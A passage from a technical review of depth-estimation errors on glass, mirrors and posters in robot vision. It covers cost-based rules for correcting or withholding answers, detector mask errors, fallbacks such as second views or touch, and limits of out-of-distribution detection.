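E₁ = p[rC + (1 − r)M] + (1 − p)[fA + (1 − f)B].

Subtracting E₁ from E₀ leaves p·r·(M − C) − (1 − p)·f·(A − B), so correction lowers the mean error when

p·r·(M − C) > (1 − p)·f·(A − B).

The following example uses invented numbers. The detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The errors are M = 100 mm, C = 30 mm, B = 10 mm and A = 40 mm. The same detector and corrector work in two buildings, one with ten times as much glass as the other.

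| | Failure inputs 5% | Failure inputs 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error without correction (mm) | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| Error removed from failure inputs (mm) | 3.15 | 0.32 |
| Error added to ordinary inputs (mm) | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Mean error with correction (mm) | 11.9 | 10.7 |
| Break-even false-alarm rate | 11% | 1.1% |
| Share of marked inputs that are real failures | 70% | 18% |

The detector does slight harm where glass is rare, but where glass is common, the correction would still help overall even with five times as many false alarms. A false-alarm rate copied from a benchmark is therefore of little use without an estimate of p for the site.

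The last row leads to a rule for a single input. If a marked input has probability q of being a real failure, correcting it pays on average when

q > (A − B) / [(M − C) + (A − B)],

which is 30 / 100, or 30%, in this example. A better corrector lowers that threshold in two ways, by reducing C and by reducing A. A plane fitted through the surroundings hardly changes a bare wall, so A is close to B there and false alarms on walls cost almost nothing. On a shelf full of boxes, the same plane would erase the boxes.

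### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Ten errors of 10 mm add as much to mean error as one of 100 mm. The small errors may not affect a robot, while the large one can make it drive into a glass door.

Suppose the detector in the glassier building has a second, more sensitive setting, with 99% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. Among 10,000 inputs, 500 are failures.

| Detector setting | Misses | False alarms | Mean error (mm) |
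|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (90% recall, 2% false alarms) | 50 | 190 | 11.9 |
| Sensitive (99% recall, 10% false alarms) | 5 | 950 | 13.9 |

The standard setting has the lower mean error. But the sensitive one avoids 45 misses and causes 760 extra false alarms, so it is better if a miss does more than about 17 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm causes a ten-second detour, a collision puts the robot out of service for an hour, and one miss in ten ends in a collision, then a miss loses 36 times as much time as a false alarm on average.

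The threshold for a single input changes in the same way. Correction is worthwhile when q, the probability that the input is a failure, exceeds K_f / (K_f + K_m), where K_m is the extra loss from leaving a failure input uncorrected and K_f is the loss from a needless correction. When K_m is 36 times K_f, the threshold is 2.7% instead of 30%. The direction of the error can matter too. A moving robot that underestimates the distance to a pane by 10 cm takes a detour, but one that overestimates it by the same amount may hit the pane.

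### Withholding an answer

A robot can stop when both the base model's depth and the corrected depth are doubtful. Chow (1957) worked out when a character-reading machine should refuse to name a character, by giving separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) developed this rule and the trade-off between errors and rejections.

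In the simplest case, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and withholding an answer has a loss of c. If the most likely label has probability π, answering has an expected loss of 1 − π, so the system should withhold its answer when π is below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of two labels and c = 0.2. The system answers when one label has a probability above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so the probabilities only need to be accurate near the threshold.

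A depth pipeline can trust the base model, correct its output or stop. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that trusting the base model on glass incurs a loss of 100, a needless correction 10, and stopping 2. For a region that is glass with probability q, the expected losses are 100q for trusting, 10(1 − q) for correcting and 2 for stopping. Trusting has the lowest expected loss when q is below 2%, correcting has the lowest when q is above 80%, and the robot should stop in between. If the loss from stopping were more than about 9.1, stopping would never be the best option, and the pipeline should switch from trusting to correcting when q passes about 9.1%.

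This calculation assumes that the corrector always succeeds on glass. If it fails on one pane in ten, and a failure again carries a loss of 100, the expected loss from correcting is 10(1 − q) + 10q, which is 10 for every q. Stopping then has a lower expected loss than correcting even when glass is certain (q = 1), unless a separate check can identify the bad corrections.

Chow's rule also assumes exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible to know in practice. A glass detector's scores, such as L+GNet's tightly bunched ones, are not exact probabilities. An alternative is to run the detector on labelled images and choose the two thresholds that give the lowest total cost. The 2018 paper cites research in which this did better than Chow's rule on real data.

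*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) derives the matching rule for predictions that are numbers, such as depth, instead of labels. Under squared error, the best single answer is the mean of the possible values, and its expected squared error is their variance. The system should therefore withhold the depth when the variance exceeds the penalty for withholding. In the worked example, the surface is either the glass at 0.50 m or the wall at 0.60 m, so the variance is 100q(1 − q) square centimetres. If withholding is as bad as a 2 cm error, the penalty is 4 square centimetres, and the system should withhold whenever q is between about 4% and 96%. When q is 50%, the answer with the lowest expected squared error is 0.55 m, where there is no surface.

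In practice nobody knows this variance, so Cheng and colleagues train a second output to accept or reject each prediction directly. They warn that if the predictions are still very poor early in training, rejecting everything gives the lowest loss.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between withholding a prediction because the answer is ambiguous and withholding it because the input is unlike the training data. This is similar to the earlier division into ambiguous and rare inputs. Most standard networks learn only how the answer depends on the input, so their confidence can show that an answer is ambiguous but not that an input is unfamiliar.

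### Error against the share answered

A detector or confidence score offers a whole range of thresholds. Engineers compare them by plotting the error on the answers that the system gives against the share of inputs that it answers. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines the two axes. Let g be 1 when the system answers and 0 when it withholds, and let ℓ be the error of the answer. Then

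coverage = E[g] and selective risk = E[ℓ·g] / E[g],

where E denotes the average over all inputs. A useful score makes the risk fall quickly as the system withholds its least certain answers.

*Do Deep Stereo Models Learn Shape Priors?* (2026) reports encouraging results for stereo. Its model draws ten disparity maps for each image pair and uses their spread at each pixel as the uncertainty. On 100 test scenes, keeping the more certain half of the pixels cut the mean error from 0.146 to 0.008 pixels. Ranking the pixels by their true error would have cut it to 0.005. The uncertainty was about five times higher at object edges than inside objects, so much of the gain probably came from dropping edge pixels. The test did not measure glass separately, and there all ten maps could show the wall behind the glass, which would give a wrong depth with low uncertainty.

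A network's confidence can also reflect the context of a scene instead of its own error. *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* (2026) found that VGGT's uncertainty only weakly matched its actual errors. On a model of a building whose windows contained no real glass, the depth was more accurate than the uncertainty suggested. The researchers suspect that VGGT had learned to treat windows as generally difficult. A decision rule based on this uncertainty would stop for harmless windows.

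The area under such a curve is the usual summary, but it can mislead. Suppose a system ranks 100 regions by confidence and its most confident answer is wrong. If it answers only for that region, the selective risk is 100%, although it has given a wrong depth for only one region in 100. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes counting these silent failures as a share of all inputs, which is E[ℓ·g] without dividing by coverage. This number is often more useful for a robot, because it is the rate at which the robot acts on wrong depth.

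An engineer may also want a limit on errors that is guaranteed in advance. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) obtains one through conformal prediction, which sets thresholds using labelled examples kept out of training. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the data's distribution, but only if new inputs resemble the labelled ones. Moving to a new building can break that condition.

### When no camera movement can settle the question

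All these rules start from a fixed image. A corridor seen through a doorway can look exactly like its reflection in a mirror, its picture on a screen, or the same corridor behind a pane of glass, but the nearest solid surface is in a different place in each case. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (Karim, Samin and colleagues, 2026) studies whether moving the camera could tell these cases apart.

Their system, Intervene3D, starts with one image and a depth estimate from an unmodified network. It then proceeds as follows.

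1. For each of the four explanations (opening, screen, mirror and pane), it calculates how the image would change after each camera movement on a fixed list.
2. For each pair of explanations, it finds the movement after which their predicted images differ most.
3. If some pair that is still in contention differs by less than a threshold, such as 1 pixel, even after its best movement, the system withholds its answer.
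4. Otherwise, it selects a movement, compares the new image with the predictions, and returns the surface that belongs to the best match.

A picture on a screen is flat, so when the camera moves, its parts shift like points on one plane, whereas the parts of a real corridor shift by different amounts. If the camera moves sideways by b, points at depths Z₁ and Z₂ shift relative to each other by fb·|1/Z₁ − 1/Z₂| pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 700 pixels and content at 2 m and 4 m, a 6 mm movement gives a difference of about 1 pixel. If the content lies between 2.0 m and 2.1 m, the camera has to move 6 cm to give the same difference.

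A flat mirror is much harder to tell from an opening, because its reflection shifts as a real room would when the robot moves. Telling the two apart requires an extra clue, such as the robot's own reflection.

The choice of movement matters when several pairs still have to be separated. Suppose that one movement separates three pairs by 10, 10 and 0.2 pixels and another separates each by 3 pixels. The first has the larger sum but leaves one pair unresolved, so Intervene3D picks the movement with the largest minimum separation. In simulated scenes with exact image points, movements of up to 30 cm and turns of up to 10 degrees, it answered 61.0% of scenes with this rule, against 43.1% with the sum. Every answer was right under both rules. On scenes that no movement could resolve, the sum version gave no confident answers when it could withhold them, but gave confident answers on 76.4% when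 it could not. Raising the sideways limit to 1 m increased the share of resolvable scenes only from 62.8% to 72.8%.

The results on photographs are more mixed. The researchers tested twelve single-image depth networks on 135 regions showing printed sheets or posters, using existing pictures taken from several positions. One change of viewpoint lowered the median depth error from 4.35% to 2.98%, but the result was worse than the network's original depth estimate in 9.3% of cases. The selected viewpoints were typically 20 cm and 22 degrees apart.

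Karim and colleagues also compared withholding with plain detection and replacement. On 404 stereo photographs of sheets, posters and monitors, they replaced the depth in every region that a general object detector found with a plane fitted to a 24-pixel ring around it. The median error was 2.84%, but the depth got worse in 52.7% of cases. They also used Intervene3D to decide whether to replace the depth, and kept the network's depth when Intervene3D withheld an answer. The median error was then 2.89%, and the depth got worse in only 0.8% of cases. Every region was a flat panel, so false detections did not cause the harm. Plain replacement made the depth worse because many of the networks' depths were already good and the ring was sometimes at the wrong depth.

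Much of this safety comes from rarely changing the network's depth. The system withheld an answer in 69.8% of cases, and the published accuracy implies that it replaced the depth in only about 10%. One stereo pair could not resolve two thirds of the images that fooled a network. Keeping the network's depth when the system withholds an answer is fine for an accuracy score, but a robot about to move through the region should treat a withheld answer as a reason to stop.

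The same caution applies to a test on 1,433 mirror regions from indoor video. The share of all cases with depths more than 10% wrong fell from 35.3% to 5.0%, entirely because the system withheld 75.8% of its answers. About 21% of the answers it did give were still that far off (5.0 / 24.2). In another recording of a wall mirror, a small lamp fixed to the camera supplied the missing information, and the system chose correctly in 87.7% of cases, compared with 33.3% when it moved at random. The lamp is a cheap addition to a robot, but the evidence comes from a single mirror.

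The results for clear glass are mostly negative. In the basic model, a pane and an opening produce the same image after every camera movement, and the system withheld an answer on all of these scenes. Adding the pane's faint reflections to the simulation made 22.7% of the pane scenes resolvable. No pane scene was resolvable when all the reflected markers had moderate or high contrast, because the pane then looked like a mirror. None of the tests with camera movement used a real pane.

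### Checking the corrector's own output

A corrector can produce a depth for almost any input, so its output needs a test before the robot uses it. For a plane fitted to a frame, the simplest test is to measure how closely the frame's points lie to the plane. Three points always fit exactly, so the test needs at least four. In the earlier glass door example, the plane through three corners predicts a disparity of 14.0 pixels at the bottom right corner. A reading of 14.1 there supports the fit, but a reading of 8.75, which corresponds to a wall 4 m away, means that at least one of the four points is not on the frame.

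Karim and colleagues screened their photographs by requiring at least 90% of the reference disparities inside a region to lie within 1 pixel of a plane. A robot could apply the same limit to the points on a frame. The test catches scattered or mixed surroundings, but not surroundings that are consistently at the wrong depth.

A second test checks the order of the surfaces. When the base model outputs the depth of the background behind a clear pane or of the virtual room behind a mirror, the true surface must be nearer, so a correction that increases the depth is suspect. A bad correction can still pass both tests. For example, one that places the earlier free-standing mirror at the depth of the wall behind it would pass, because the plane fits well and is nearer than the reflected room.

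A useful test for ClearGrasp's solver would be to run it twice with slightly different boundary values. The depth of a well-anchored glass should hardly change, while that of an enclosed one should change noticeably. The test adds one run of the solver.

Comparing the corrected depth with the photographs works for a poster, because its printed texture lies on the surface. With clear glass, the photographs show the wall behind the pane, so the check would reject the pane's correct depth and accept the original estimate, which matches the wall.

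The best of several explanations can still fit poorly, so a system should also check how well it fits. Intervene3D has an optional check that withholds the answer if the best explanation misses the observed image points by more than 2 pixels. On simulated, strongly curved mirrors, which none of its four explanations describes, the check cut wrong answers from 56.8% to 12.4%. It caught only 4.2% of water-like surfaces, because a flat mirror usually matched them to within 2 pixels. The tests on photographs did not use this check. In one of them, both explanations differed from the new picture by more than 150 grey levels, but the system still returned the closer one, which was wrong.

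A learned corrector can also estimate where its own output is unreliable. In *UA-Depth*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a network that outputs an uncertainty with each corrected depth and updates both over several rounds. They report that using the uncertainty to select or reweight points improved estimates of object position and the ranking of grasps. A robot can then avoid the uncertain parts of an object without discarding the rest.

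### Choosing a fallback

When these tests fail, the robot needs new information, more time or someone else's judgement.

| Fallback | What it needs | Main cost | When it does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second view | Free space and a known camera movement | Movement and another round of processing | The pane or mirror gives no distinguishing clue |
| Another sensor | Extra hardware or access to raw signals, and alignment | Purchase and upkeep | It fails on the same surface or locates it too coarsely |
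| Touch | A reachable surface and a force sensor | Time, and the risk of tipping or marking the object | The robot needs the shape far from the contact point |
| Slowing down | Room to brake | Lost time | Later images are no clearer |
| A person | Someone available, with time to respond | Labour and waiting | The decision cannot wait |

A second view is a natural choice for a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. *GraspView* (2025) combines several colour views and uses the arm's known movements to set the scale. It reports better grasping than systems with one view or a depth camera, especially on transparent objects. *A General One-Shot Multimodal Active Perception Framework for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that planning views step by step adds time and motion, and proposes predicting one good viewpoint and moving there directly. On photographs, Intervene3D took 0.46 to 1.14 seconds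 per image, mostly to run the depth network. A real arm would also need time to move.

Moving the arm for a better look may cause it to hit the object being viewed. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) advises separating uncertainty that another look can resolve from uncertainty that it cannot. If another look is unlikely to change the decision or is too dangerous, it can be better to stop, retreat or ask a person.

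The camera may already supply other sensor data that can help. *ASGrasp* (2024) works from an active stereo camera's raw infrared images instead of its finished depth map. It reports a success rate above 90% in grasping transparent objects, without training on real images. *ASGrasp* uses this as its main method, so its value as a fallback after another corrector has failed is untested. For a glass pane in a doorway, ultrasound is the better candidate.

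Touch gives an accurate depth at one point, which is sometimes enough. For the enclosed glass on which ClearGrasp's solver fails, a single contact would supply the missing distance, and the solver could use it to compute depth at the other pixels. The robot has to touch lightly, and it should not touch objects that spill easily, such as a full wine glass.

Slowing down gives the robot more time to use the other fallbacks, though it doesn't provide depth by itself. If a robot needs 0.12 seconds to detect glass and brakes at 1 m/s², it stops in 62 cm from 1 m/s and in about 18 cm from 0.5 m/s. Halving the speed can therefore prevent a collision with a pane that the robot detects only 30 cm away.

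Asking a person is the most flexible fallback, but only if the system can wait safely for the answer, as a parked warehouse robot can. A car cannot wait, although Tesla's driver-assistance system relies on the driver to take over. When a box hides the foot of the drinking glass, the arm doesn't need a person's help if it can move sideways until the foot comes into view. A robot that can't tell whether a door frame holds a clean pane of glass should stop short of the frame, take an ultrasound reading, and call for help if the reading is unclear.

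## What happens when the detector is wrong

A correction that works well with an accurate mask can do more harm than good with a poor one. Costanzino and colleagues showed this in an experiment with repainting, their method for making training labels. They used it as a run-time correction and varied only the masks.

### The same correction with true and predicted masks

The researchers used DPT, the single-image network from their labelling experiments, as the base model and tested it on the 228 images in Booster's training set. As before, they painted the transparent and mirror surfaces in five colours and combined DPT's five estimates. They did this once with Booster's hand-drawn masks and once with masks from two detectors, Trans2Seg for transparent objects and MirrorNet for mirrors. Neither detector had been trained on Booster.

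The table gives the mean absolute error in millimetres. For the last two rows, the researchers instead retrained DPT on unedited photographs, using depth maps from painted copies as labels, and tested it on unedited images without a detector.

| | Transparent and mirror pixels | All other pixels |
|---|---|---|
| DPT without correction | 113 | 73 |
| Painted, true masks | 57 | 64 |
| Painted, predicted masks | 111 | 99 |
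| Retrained with true masks | 68 | 66 |
| Retrained with predicted masks | 71 | 67 |

True masks halved the error on glass and mirrors. Predicted masks reduced that error by about 2 mm but increased the error everywhere else by about 25 mm, so the error over whole images rose from 75 to 98 mm. With changes of this size, the earlier break-even condition implies that predicted masks would lower the overall error only if more than 90% of a scene's pixels were glass or mirror.

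Even the 2 mm gain on glass is doubtful. The root mean square error there fell from 136 to 123 mm, but the share of pixels within a ratio of 1.05 of the true depth also fell, from 37.7% to 31.8%. The predicted masks apparently removed some of the largest errors while making nearly correct pixels less accurate. MiDaS, a second single-image network, followed the same pattern. Its error on glass and mirrors was 122 mm uncorrected, 77 mm with true masks and 113 mm with predicted masks. On other pixels, the errors were 91, 86 and 108 mm respectively.

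### Overextended masks and the rescaling

Costanzino and colleagues attribute the failure to detectors that generalised badly to Booster, and they show masks that spread far beyond the glass. The paint then also covers ordinary surfaces, hiding their texture and the edges between them. DPT estimates depth for what looks like one large object in a single colour, with an outline that matches nothing in the room. Using five colours doesn't help, because all five versions have the same wrong outline.

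The way the researchers scored the results also affects the figures for ordinary pixels. DPT's output has no units, so before scoring they fitted one scale and one shift per image to the true values, using every valid pixel. A large error in one region changes the fit and therefore moves every other pixel too. Here is a small example, with disparities in pixels:

| | Wall 1 | Wall 2 | Wall 3 | Wall 4 | Glass |
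|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True disparity | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Network output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| After rescaling | 19.2 | 26.9 | 34.6 | 42.3 | 26.9 |

The network is right about the four wall pixels and wrong only about the glass, where it should output 5. If it did, a scale of 10 and a shift of 0 would fit all five pixels exactly. With the network's wrong output, the best fit is instead a scale of 7.7 and a shift of 11.5. Compared with the correct scale and shift, this fit reduces the error at the glass from 30 pixels to 23 but raises the average error at the wall pixels from 0 to 5.8.

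The rise from 73 to 99 mm on ordinary pixels therefore includes both real damage under the paint and error that the rescaling spread from elsewhere, and the published averages can't separate the two. The rescaling probably also explains part of the improvement from 73 to 64 mm with true masks, which left those pixels unpainted. A robot has no true depth to fit to. If it instead aligns single-image depth with stereo depth outside the mask, bad estimates under the paint can't distort the fit. However, a pane that the detector missed can still distort it, because its false stereo depth is treated as reliable.

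The experiment shows that a poor detector can cancel the whole benefit of a correction, but the paper gives no overlap scores for the predicted masks, so we can't tell how poor the detector has to be. Trans2Seg and MirrorNet are much less accurate than the detectors of 2026, which would probably do less damage on the same images.

### The same kind of mask used for training

Retraining with predicted masks gave errors of 71 and 67 mm, almost as low as retraining with true masks. The predicted masks came from new photographs in Trans10K and MSD, the collections the two detectors had trained on, where predicted and true masks often led to similar depth maps. The predicted masks were therefore probably fairly accurate, so the result doesn't prove that training tolerates bad ones.

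A test with stereo networks is stricter because its predicted masks came from Booster itself. The researchers used these masks to make merged labels, then retrained both networks on the labels. The mean disparity error on glass and mirrors fell from 13.5 to 6.6 pixels for RAFT-Stereo and from 12.4 to 4.1 for CREStereo. With true masks, it fell to 5.8 and 5.0 respectively, so CREStereo's mean error was lower with the predicted masks, although its share of bad pixels was higher. But RAFT-Stereo's share of bad pixels over the whole image rose from 17.4% to 19.6%.

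The difference is probably because mask errors vary between training images, so a network can still learn what most of the labels have in common. At run time the errors don't average out, and a bad mask leads directly to a bad depth map. Painting with true masks still had the lowest error of all on glass and mirrors, 57 mm, so the detector was the weak point in the run-time version.

### Newer tests of damaged masks

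To degrade the mirror mask, Kim and colleagues pasted increasing numbers of random patches over the mirror in their eight rendered scenes. They ran a mirror detector on the altered images and measured how much the resulting mask overlapped the true one. They then estimated the mirror's plane both by fitting it to 3D points along the mask's edge and by using the method described earlier, which paints the mirror first and fits the plane to the predicted points inside the mask.

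Both became less accurate as the overlap fell, but the fit to the inside lost much less accuracy. At an overlap of about 0.6, it still produced better new views of the room than the original view-generating model, which did not treat mirrors specially.

This is encouraging for mirrors, with some reservations. The scores compare generated pictures with true ones and do not measure depth. The edge version also skipped the painting, so the choice of points was not the only difference between the two methods. The networks that predict 3D points consistently predicted a flat surface when the mirror was painted, but without paint they sometimes predicted a hole in the wall instead. The pasted patches also resemble objects standing in front of the mirror, so they probably caused gaps in the mask more often than they extended it beyond the frame. Even with an accurate mask, the method can fail if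 the mirror is very small or mostly out of view.

Painting still works with a poor mask here because a plane has only three unknowns. Thousands of points inside the mask help determine them, and RANSAC discards the points that don't fit the plane. In the DPT experiment, every painted pixel kept its own estimated depth, so nothing removed the bad estimates.

Flat paint again did badly on real drinking glasses and other small objects. Wang and colleagues tested it on ClearGrasp's real images, using predicted masks, three colours and Depth Anything V3. Painting raised the root mean square error on transparent objects from 24.0 mm to 33.1 mm. They blame inaccurate outlines and the paint itself, which removes the shading that reveals a curved shape. They did not run the test with true masks, so how much each cause contributed is unknown.

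The researchers' own system, SeeClear, used the same masks and reduced the error to 21.5 mm. It replaces the glass with a generated opaque surface that keeps plausible shading. When they gave it only a very loose outline, a box around each object, the error was 23.0 mm, still lower than without correction. Marking the object with a point gave an error of 22.4 mm.

Two parts of SeeClear make it less sensitive to errors in the detector's outline. During training, the software adds small circles and rectangles to the edges of the masks or cuts them out, so the network learns to work with ragged outlines. At run time, a second small network selects which pixels to take from the edited picture and which from the original. Without it, the error rose only slightly, to 21.7 mm. The second network also keeps only regions that touch the detector's mask, so it can correct an outline but cannot recover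 an object that the detector missed completely.

An accurate mask helps only if the next program uses it. Yin and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model, whether moving in a given direction risked a collision. It answered 52.6% of the questions correctly from photographs alone, but 36.0% when they added depth maps with wrong mirror depth. Guessing would score 33.3%. Overlaying human-drawn mirror masks on both the photograph and the depth map raised accuracy only to 38.3%.

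The drop seems to have come from the wrong depth, and not just from having a second image to process. On 10,000 questions about scenes without reflections, depth maps changed the accuracy of each of four models by less than one percentage point. But the masks may also have confused the model, because adding them to the photographs without any depth lowered its accuracy on collisions too, to 45.7%. A pipeline should delete or replace the depth under a mask rather than rely on a later program to interpret the mask.

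### Four kinds of detector error

A detector can miss a whole object, miss part of one, draw the outline too loosely, or mark something ordinary. The usual scores don't distinguish these cases well. For a glass that covers 1,000 pixels, a mask that leaves out 200 of them has the same overlap, 0.80, as a mask that covers all 1,000 and another 250 around them.

Recall separates those two masks, but it doesn't show how the missed pixels are distributed among objects. Suppose ten glasses of equal size stand on a table and the detector finds 90% of their pixels. It may have masked nine glasses well and missed the tenth entirely, or it may have missed a tenth of every glass, which leaves false readings on all ten. A test should therefore count missed objects as well as missed pixels.

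When the detector misses a whole object, the corrector never runs, so the checks on its output have nothing to check. The depth map still shows the wall behind the object, and only a second detector or another sensor could catch the error.

The effect of a partial miss depends on the corrector. In ClearGrasp's solver, each false reading the mask misses pulls the depth around it towards the wall. Fitting a plane to a frame can produce larger errors, because the fit uses readings from just outside the mask, so missing even a narrow strip can distort the whole pane. Take the earlier glass door, whose left side is at 2.00 m and right side at 2.50 m. If the mask stops just short of the right-hand upright, the readings there come from the wall 4 m away, with a disparity of 8.75 pixels instead of 14. The plane then gives 13.1 pixels at the centre of the door, which puts the centre at 2.67 m instead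 of 2.22 m, and the right side moves back to 4 m.

Loose outlines are common because a small margin covers many pixels. The 10 cm glass at 0.50 m is 140 pixels high and covers roughly 14,000 pixels if it is about 100 pixels wide. A mask with a 5-pixel margin on every side covers 16,500 pixels, for an overlap of 85%, and a 10-pixel margin lowers the overlap to 73%. People don't draw exact outlines either. Yin and colleagues had a batch of masks redrawn only when two annotators' outlines overlapped by less than 85% on average.

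Even a 10-pixel margin around the glass causes a depth error in a corrector that fits a known shape. The mask is then 160 pixels high, so the size formula puts the glass at 700 × 0.10 / 160 = 0.44 m, 6 cm too close. If the mask instead misses the top 20 pixels of the glass, the formula gives 0.58 m, 8 cm too far.

When the detector falsely reports glass, the corrector treats whatever is there as glass. The effect depends on how well the corrector's assumption fits the real object. In the earlier example, assuming a plane erases a shelf of boxes but hardly changes a bare wall.

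| Detector error | ClearGrasp's solver | Plane from the frame | Flat paint and single-image depth | Known shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole object missed | False depth remains | False depth remains | False depth remains | False depth remains |
| Part missed | False readings pull on their neighbours | Readings beside the mask may come from the background | The painted outline has the wrong shape | The object seems smaller and too far away |
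| Loose outline | Usually rebuilds the surplus | Little harm if the wall is level with the frame | Ordinary surfaces and edges vanish | The object seems larger and too close |
| False alarm | Rebuilds the surface if its normals and edges are right | Adds a flat pane | Hides an ordinary object | Fits a glass that is not there |

### Why ClearGrasp tolerates a loose mask

ClearGrasp's detector wrongly marked about 53 pixels as glass for every 100 pixels of actual glass. In the last example, that much error would form a margin about 14 pixels wide around the glass. Correction still reduced the depth error. Flat painting apparently failed on Booster because the masks had the same kind of fault.

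The two methods remove different data. ClearGrasp deletes depth readings but leaves the colour image unchanged. Its networks estimate surface normals and edges from that image without using the mask, so they can still use details such as the wood grain of the table and the foot of the glass. If the mask mistakenly covers a strip of table, the solver loses some good depth readings but still has the normals and edges it needs to rebuild them.

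The five-pixel row shows why this usually works. If the row continues over the table on both sides and the mask covers one extra table pixel at each end, the normals there imply no change in depth. The solver therefore carries the 0.60 m reading inwards over one more pixel, and the depths on the glass stay the same. Each extra pixel does add another estimated step between the trusted depth and the glass, so errors in the normals can build up further. A loose mask stops working when it covers all the table up to the nearest occlusion boundary, because the glass then has no trusted depth to start from, just as when a box hides its foot.

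Painting, by contrast, edits the photograph, which is the only evidence a single-image network has. If the mask extends past the object, the paint hides the texture of the extra pixels and creates a false contour at its edge. Painting can also cause depth errors outside the mask, because the network uses the whole image to estimate each depth, whereas ClearGrasp's solver keeps the readings outside the mask almost fixed. A pipeline that paints could limit these errors by copying only the masked pixels from the new depth map and keeping the original depth elsewhere, but the extra pixels inside the mask would still be wrong.

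The two correctors therefore need different detector settings. For ClearGrasp, a mask that is somewhat too large is safer than one that leaves false readings behind. Flat painting needs an accurate outline, because a mask that is too large or too small is unsafe.

### When stereo and the detector fail on the same pane

Suppose stereo gives a wrong depth on 50% of the glass panes in a building and the detector misses 10% of all panes. The dangerous panes are those where stereo gives a wrong depth and the detector misses the pane. If the two failures are independent, this happens on 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of the panes.

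Independence is a hopeful assumption. The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(stereo fails) × P(detector misses, given that stereo fails).

Out of 1,000 panes, stereo fails on 500 and the detector misses 100. If stereo fails on all 100 missed panes, both fail on 10% of the panes, twice the 5% estimate from multiplying their failure rates. The detector then misses 20% of the panes where the robot needs it and none of the others. In the best case, stereo is right on every missed pane, and the joint failure rate is zero.

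The detector will probably tend to miss the same panes that fool stereo. A very clean pane lets stereo match the wall behind it and lacks the dirt and reflections that a detector could use. Dirt or frosting makes the pane easier for both to detect. When the camera is too close to the pane, the frame can be out of view while the wall behind is still clearly visible, so the detector loses a cue and stereo still matches the wall.

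Overall recall does not measure how often the detector misses panes on which stereo fails. An engineer has to collect panes where stereo is known to fail and measure the detector's miss rate on those alone. If the detector misses 10 of 100 such panes, its true miss rate is probably between about 6% and 17%, which is enough to rule out the worst case of 20%.

Misses in repeated images can also share a cause, because consecutive images show the same clean pane in the same light from nearly the same place. If a detector misses a pane in 10% of images, the chance that it misses the pane three times in a row could stay close to one in ten, compared with one in 1,000 if the misses were independent.

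A second network does not always correct the first one's errors. In SeeClear, SAM 3 can correct an outline, but if Trans4Trans finds nothing, SAM 3 has no location to work from. Two networks that search the image separately would be more independent, but they could still fail together if they were trained on the same photographs or if the camera lens is dirty. Ultrasound fails for different reasons from a camera, so adding it helps more than its accuracy alone would suggest.

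### Failures that nobody listed

A glass detector can have perfect recall on glass and still miss many depth failures. Suppose a robot's log contains 1,000 cases of badly wrong depth, 900 on glass and 100 on other things. A detector that finds 95% of the glass cases covers 855 cases, or 85.5% of the total. Improving it to 100% raises that only to 90%. At some point, finding out what the other 100 cases are is worth more than improving the glass detector further.

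The list of known failures often reflects which photographs were easiest to collect. Yin and colleagues found that existing collections of mirror images with depth mostly show flat mirrors indoors. They took 430 new pictures to add rarer surfaces such as convex mirrors, vehicle side mirrors, and water. A detector trained only on the older collections would have had little chance to learn to detect these surfaces.

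General confidence scores and out-of-distribution detectors are usually used to catch failures that aren't on the list of known ones, but they have the same weaknesses here as on clear glass. Comparing the predicted depth with a second sensor's readings is more promising, because a disagreement can reveal an error even if no one has identified its cause. A person can then review the logged disagreements and add the common ones to the list.

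### What a detector can learn in principle

Better training cannot remove every one of these limits. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied detectors that see only ordinary examples in training and must then recognise unfamiliar inputs of any kind. If a share α of the inputs is unfamiliar, the detector's average error, or risk, is

R = (1 − α)·R_in + α·R_out,

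where R_in is its risk on familiar inputs and R_out its risk on unfamiliar ones. The problem counts as learnable if, with enough ordinary examples, some training method always comes close to the best detector available, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone has been proved impossible in general. A basic obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar source. Suppose a detector is trained only on pictures of open doorways. In one building, the unfamiliar inputs are pictures of posters, and the detector should accept every picture of a doorway. In another, they are pictures of glass panes so clean that they look exactly like open doorways. If such panes are common enough, the detector should reject every picture that looks like an open doorway. The training pictures are identical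 in both cases, so no training method can learn from them which rule the detector needs.

Fang and colleagues prove that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they do not overlap with familiar ones. This happens when the available detectors have limited complexity but must accept an unlimited variety of familiar inputs. They also prove that learning is possible under narrower conditions, including some in which only a limited set of data distributions can occur. It is therefore unrealistic to promise that a detector will catch every unknown failure, though a guarantee for a restricted setting, such as one warehouse with a fixed camera, may be achievable.

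These theorems do not cover a detector trained on labelled glass, because it has more information, but even that detector cannot distinguish two identical images. If 30% of a set of identical-looking door frames contain glass, the detector must give the same answer for all of them, so it will either miss every pane or raise a false alarm on the 70% without glass. The robot needs a different measurement to do better.

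Adversarial inputs are images that someone has altered slightly on purpose to fool a network. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a reliable detector of such images could, given enough computing time, be turned into a classifier that resists somewhat smaller alterations. Such classifiers are hard to build, so detecting the altered images is not an easy alternative. The proof covers classification under deliberate attack, so it sets no limit on detecting ordinary glass. It is a reason for caution where someone might tamper with the scene, for example by sticking a printed pattern on a door.

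## Testing the whole system on robots and on the road

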